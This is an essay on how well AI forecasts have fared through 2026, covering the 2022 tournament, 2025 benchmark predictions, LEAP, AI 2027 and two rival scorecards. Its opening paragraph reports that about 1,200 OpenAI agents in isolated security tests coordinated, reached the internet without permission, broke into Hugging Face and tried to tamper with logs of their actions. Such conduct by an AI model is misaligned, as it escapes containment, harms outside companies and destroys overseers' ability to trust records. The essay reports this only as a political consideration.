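A serious accident could change the politics quickly. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to complete security tests in isolation set up a shared message board, gained access to the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents also tried to tamper with records of their actions. A similar incident that killed people might persuade governments to impose limits that now seem unrealistic.

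Rules on the use of AI are more likely than rules on its development, because governments already license doctors, drivers and medicines. Cunningham and his co-authors expect that political and regulatory constraints could slow deployment substantially even if AI can sustain its own progress. Slower deployment would support Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of gradual change without delaying Clark's or Amodei's milestones.

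Forecasts of fast progress will need much later dates if, by 2029, the United States and China have an agreement in force that sets binding limits on how companies train AI or use it for their own research, and that lets each country verify the other's compliance. If the only new laws by then concern disclosure and particular uses, regulation will probably have had little effect on what AI can do by the end of 2031.

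## How earlier forecasts have turned out

Nobody can score a forecast for 2031 yet, but many forecasts made since 2022 have come due, and AI has reached the milestones in others years before the predicted dates. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the 2016 survey in the AI Impacts series, acknowledged that experts might be unable to foresee AI progress, since a long study of politics had found experts less accurate than crude statistical extrapolation. It was still hopeful, because progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy had been very regular over long periods, and because a combination of many forecasts usually beats a random individual's. Respondents expected AI to reach many of the survey's milestones within ten years, so the outcomes would later show how reliable individual experts were.

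### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT launched, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They forecast events in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease, and tried to change one another's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the forecasts on the 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. The probabilities below are for four AI results that later occurred, and come from the institute's summary of that report, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

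| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

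These probabilities give the superforecasters an average Brier score of 0.82 and the experts 0.58, where lower is better. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Some events given low probabilities should happen even when the forecasts are good, but here all four did.

Better language models contributed to all four events, though, so these were not separate surprises. If the events were independent, the chance of all four would be about one in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and one in 500 on the experts', and the results would favour the experts by 65 to one. If the three test scores were instead certain whenever the Olympiad gold medal was won, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the medal, and the results would favour the experts by less than four to one.

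Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both did far better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have placed them around the third percentile of the tournament's participants. The experts' higher expectations made them less accurate on climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.60 million from experts and 0.32 million from superforecasters. Specialists may expect more progress in their own field than other forecasters do, which would explain why they were closer on AI but further off on carbon capture.

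Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing changes and the other that the current trend continues. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not clearly beat the trend rule either. The choice of questions gave the rules some advantage, since many concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. But *AI forecasting two years in*, an older exercise that scored forecasts on MATH and MMLU, left its author somewhat more optimistic that experts could be accurate, given a little training and the right incentives.

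### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people, mostly followers of its newsletter and social media posts, to forecast the year's progress. Many were early in AI careers, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Measure | When asked | Median forecast | Result |
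|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
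| Americans who call computers or advancing technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

People who were unusually confident of fast progress were about right on two of the five tests, too low on two and too high on one. Their forecasts for effects outside the tests were worse. They also gave OpenAI a 60% chance of raising its official risk rating for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three, so these forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving each a 50% chance.

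An outdated starting figure accounts for part of the revenue error. The survey's figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true total by the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure and closed 40% of the gap between forecast and actual revenue. The rest of the gap is there because forecasters underestimated growth, which was 4.8-fold.

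Flaws in SWE-bench Verified may explain why scores stopped near 80%. In its article, Epoch estimated that 5% to 10% of the questions were flawed and found the plateau puzzling. In February 2026, according to The Decoder, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that rejected correct solutions. Those 82 or more problems make up at least 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the others would score about 84%, so 88% may have been out of reach for any model that had not already seen the answers.

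FrontierMath allows a comparison between groups, because four of them predicted the best score for the same date:

| Group | Asked | Median forecast for the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 Metaculus users | By February 2025 | 65.7% |
| AI Digest's 421 respondents | Around the start of 2025 | 40% |
| LEAP's experts | Summer 2025 | 31% |
| LEAP's public sample | Summer 2025 | 27% |

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 scored 40.3% on FrontierMath, close to the 40.7% that Epoch used. The Metaculus users, a tiny group, were far too optimistic in *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024). LEAP's experts, whose figures come from Murphy and colleagues, were predicting several months less far ahead but still missed by almost ten points. The AI Digest group was almost exactly right.

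The actual score of 40.7% was still within the range the experts considered fairly likely, so their miss was not a failure of calibration. The median expert had given a 25% chance that the score would exceed 41.3%.

### LEAP's forecasts for 2026 and beyond

Their later FrontierMath forecasts look much less accurate. The median expert predicted a best score of 55% at the end of 2027 and 75% at the end of 2030, with a 25% chance that the 2030 score would exceed 93%. The median member of the public predicted 50% for 2030. According to Todd, the best score reached 94% in September 2026.

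Members who gave low forecasts to Murphy and colleagues thought that the fastest progress was over, that good mathematical training data was scarce, or that companies would lose interest in the benchmark. Those who gave high forecasts, and have been right so far, pointed to recent gains and to how easy it is to check answers.

Extending the trend would also have produced too low a forecast. Between April and December 2025, the best score rose from 19% to 40.7%, which nearly tripled the odds of solving a problem. The same increase in the odds again would have given 67% in mid-September 2026. Corrections to the benchmark may explain some of the remaining gap, since Epoch fixed errors in 42% of its problems in June 2026. LEAP's members made their forecasts for the uncorrected version, on which some correct answers probably counted as wrong.

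The sources also give different scores for LiveCodeBench Pro, the programming test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert forecast a score of 14% on the hard problems for 2026. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problem set for the third quarter of 2025. Todd gives 53% by the end of 2025 without naming a problem set. The organisers change the problems regularly, so the two scores may come from different sets. The 33% is the safer figure for scoring LEAP's forecast, because the institute names the problem set and says that the question will resolve at 33% or higher.

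Both figures are well above 14%, but neither is precise. If GPT-5.2's 15 problems were a random sample, its true success rate on similar problems could be anywhere from 15% to 58%, and Todd's 53% would be eight of 15 problems. A commenter on the institute's post said that four earlier models had each solved one problem, covering three different problems between them. GPT-5.2's five correct answers therefore added only two to the total AI had solved. The question also counts the best score by any model, which favours lucky results.

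The Forecasting Research Institute collected median forecasts of three to 3.5 hours for the 80% time horizon at the end of 2026, and these also look too low. METR's May measurement had already passed the public's median and nearly reached the other two, with more than seven months left in the year. Even at METR's slowest doubling time, the horizon would exceed six hours by the end of December, as Todd also forecast.

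The forecast for the share of work assisted by AI is the hardest to score. Most LEAP members expected 4% by the end of 2025, according to Todd, and the outcome was 5.7%, so they again underestimated the level, though they may have overestimated the growth. LEAP had shown them a starting figure of 2%, taken from an early draft of a study, so members who answered 4% expected the share to double. The study's later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6% for November 2024. Murphy and colleagues used the midpoint, 4.1%, which would mean the share grew by only about 40%. Because the range for 2024 already includes 5.7%, the data give little evidence of whether the share grew at all.

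Superforecasters' revenue forecast was more clearly wrong. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd predicted $225 billion for leading AI companies by the end of the year and thinks this may be too high.

In LEAP's forecasts, experts also expected AI to beat superforecasters in 2030, and the public expected it in 2033. Both dates now look too late, because the Forecasting Research Institute reported in July 2026 that AI had matched superforecasters, though it had not yet beaten them.

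### A famous problem in mathematics

In the December 2024 AI Impacts survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of these problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations that describe how fluids flow. If the proof is correct, the researchers' median was about 28 years too late.

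Mathematicians have not yet formally validated the proof, and Todd notes that validation could take several years. He also counts hundreds of other open problems as solved by October, but that figure also comes from OpenAI's own announcement. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict something like this. Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". Todd had put the chance of a Millennium Prize solution by the end of 2027 at only 7%.

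The scores of LEAP's forecasts on these problems can depend heavily on who decides whether a proof counts. The median expert's 10% forecast for the end of 2027 gets a Brier score of 0.81 (lower is better) if the organisers accept the proof by then. If the proof is right but the organisers wait for the prize committee, whose decision will come too late, the question resolves as "no" and the forecast scores 0.01.

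### Grading *AI 2027*

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that events had moved 70% to 90% as quickly as in its own scenario, *AI 2027*, which Todd counts among the most accurate forecasts of the period. At that pace, events would be about two to five months behind the scenario sixteen months after its publication. If the same pace continued, events that the scenario places at the end of 2027 would happen between spring 2028 and early 2029.

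The scenario's grade depends on what the authors measure. Actual revenue was ahead of the scenario, in which the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year that month. After METR's report on Anthropic, the authors changed their judgement of AI's help with research from far behind the scenario to five months ahead of it. An overall percentage hides these differences and mixes easy predictions with hard ones.

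The grading so far also covers only the early part of *AI 2027*. Until the middle of 2026, the scenario mostly describes better agents, bigger data centres and rising revenue, which many people who forecast AGI much later also expected. The disputed claim is that AI will then automate its own development and reach superintelligence within months. A good grade shows that the authors understood the trends of 2025 and 2026, but it is only weak evidence that they are right about the sharp acceleration that follows.

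### Two opposite scorecards

In October 2026, Todd concluded that almost everyone except company leaders had underestimated AI over the previous 18 months. He thinks the leaders were slightly too optimistic, and that people should have expected what they promised in six months to take six to 18 months.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives nearly the opposite impression. The site grades the "loudest public predictions about AI", and by 4 September it had settled five of the 11 on its list:

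| Forecaster | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI safety researcher | AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Hit |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Deep learning outperforms radiologists by 2021, so hospitals should stop training them | Missed |
| Dario Amodei | AI writes 90% of code by 2025 | Missed |
| Elon Musk | AI is smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Missed |
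| Sam Altman | AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | Missed |

The two scorecards contradict each other less than they seem to. If someone predicts a result for December 2025 and it arrives the following summer, the Ledger records a miss, while Todd records a slightly early forecast. The Ledger's method is better for judging whether to rely on a stated date, and Todd's is better for judging whether someone understands the general speed of progress.

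Todd and the Ledger also cover different kinds of question. Todd mostly scores test results and revenue, which have risen quickly. Three of the Ledger's four misses concern AI's use in the world, where change has been slower, and its only hit concerns a test of capability. Todd says that he and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic growth by now, which fits this pattern. Revenue is an exception, because it depends on people using AI but has grown faster than almost anyone predicted.

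The Ledger's selection is biased against forecasters, because widely publicized predictions tend to be extreme and those with the nearest deadlines are settled first. Its six open claims include more cautious forecasts that cannot be judged yet, such as Hassabis's of AGI in five to ten years and LeCun's of human-level AI in about a decade. The five settled claims are also too few to establish a success rate. Even if they were a random sample, one correct claim in five would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 4% to 62%.

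The Ledger's grading rules can also change a prediction's meaning. Hinton said in 2016 that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. The Ledger grades this by whether demand for radiologists or their numbers fell, and records a miss because their numbers in the United States grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That growth shows his advice to stop training radiologists was bad, but not whether the software could read scans better than people by 2021. The entry's main figure, growth of 25.7%, is a projection for 2023 to 2055. Two AI models, DeepSeek V4 and Grok, checked the verdict and agreed with it, but their agreement doesn't make the rule a test of Hinton's claim.

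Todd's selection has the opposite weakness, because a finding that "almost everyone" underestimated the pace of progress supports his March 2025 argument that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. He does report his own errors, including two LEAP forecasts that were much too slow. But that finding is overstated, since the AI Digest group predicted too much progress on SWE-bench Verified and Metaculus users did the same on FrontierMath.

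His claim that superforecasters did worse than experts also depends on the period. It holds for the AI questions in the 2022 tournament. In LEAP, the two groups gave similar forecasts for FrontierMath, and by spring 2026 the superforecasters expected slightly longer time horizons than the experts.

Todd's examples are also not independent of one another, so together they are closer to one important result than to half a dozen. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the Navier–Stokes proof all reflect how quickly reasoning models improved at mathematics and programming. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and that his forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, so the slow forecasts were all wrong for the same reason.

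Since 2022, most experts and superforecasters have underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests, while prominent individuals have often predicted changes to ordinary work too early.

### Why a good record so far says little about 2031

People who forecast the near term well don't seem to agree about the long term. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and views about long-term risks. Similarly, Epoch AI found that respondents to the AI Digest survey who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were only very slightly less accurate about 2025 than those who expected it later.

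People can agree about AI's test scores and still disagree about what they mean. Epoch's article contrasts Eli Lifland with Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away. They differ largely over how strongly high test scores indicate that AI can do real jobs, a disagreement that more test results can't settle.

Small differences between forecasts also grow with time. If one forecaster expects time horizons to double every five months and another expects every seven, their predictions differ by a factor of two after 18 months. METR's interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 alone is far wider, from five to 66 hours, so it would be hard to tell from the data which forecaster is right. Over the five years to the end of 2031, the gap grows to a factor of 11.

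Todd's rule for company leaders has the same problem. If what they promise takes one to three times as long as stated, Amodei's January 2026 suggestion that powerful AI could be two years away would mean it arrives between January 2028 and January 2032, a range that extends just past the end of 2031. Nobody knows whether a rule that worked for six-month promises also holds for longer ones.

The researchers' dates are even harder to judge. Sarma and colleagues consider it an open question whether dates in the AI Impacts surveys moved earlier because of evidence or because of the old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years ahead. The dates in the last two rounds were 24 and 18 years away, both within that range. If the habit is responsible, the dates in the next few surveys will stay about 18 years away. If researchers are responding to evidence, the gap should keep shrinking as long as AI keeps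 improving quickly.

The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligence, will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, their Brier scores will be 0.98 and 0.83, which would count against both groups. If he doesn't, they will score 0.0001 and 0.0081, and the result will show almost nothing about which group understood AI better.
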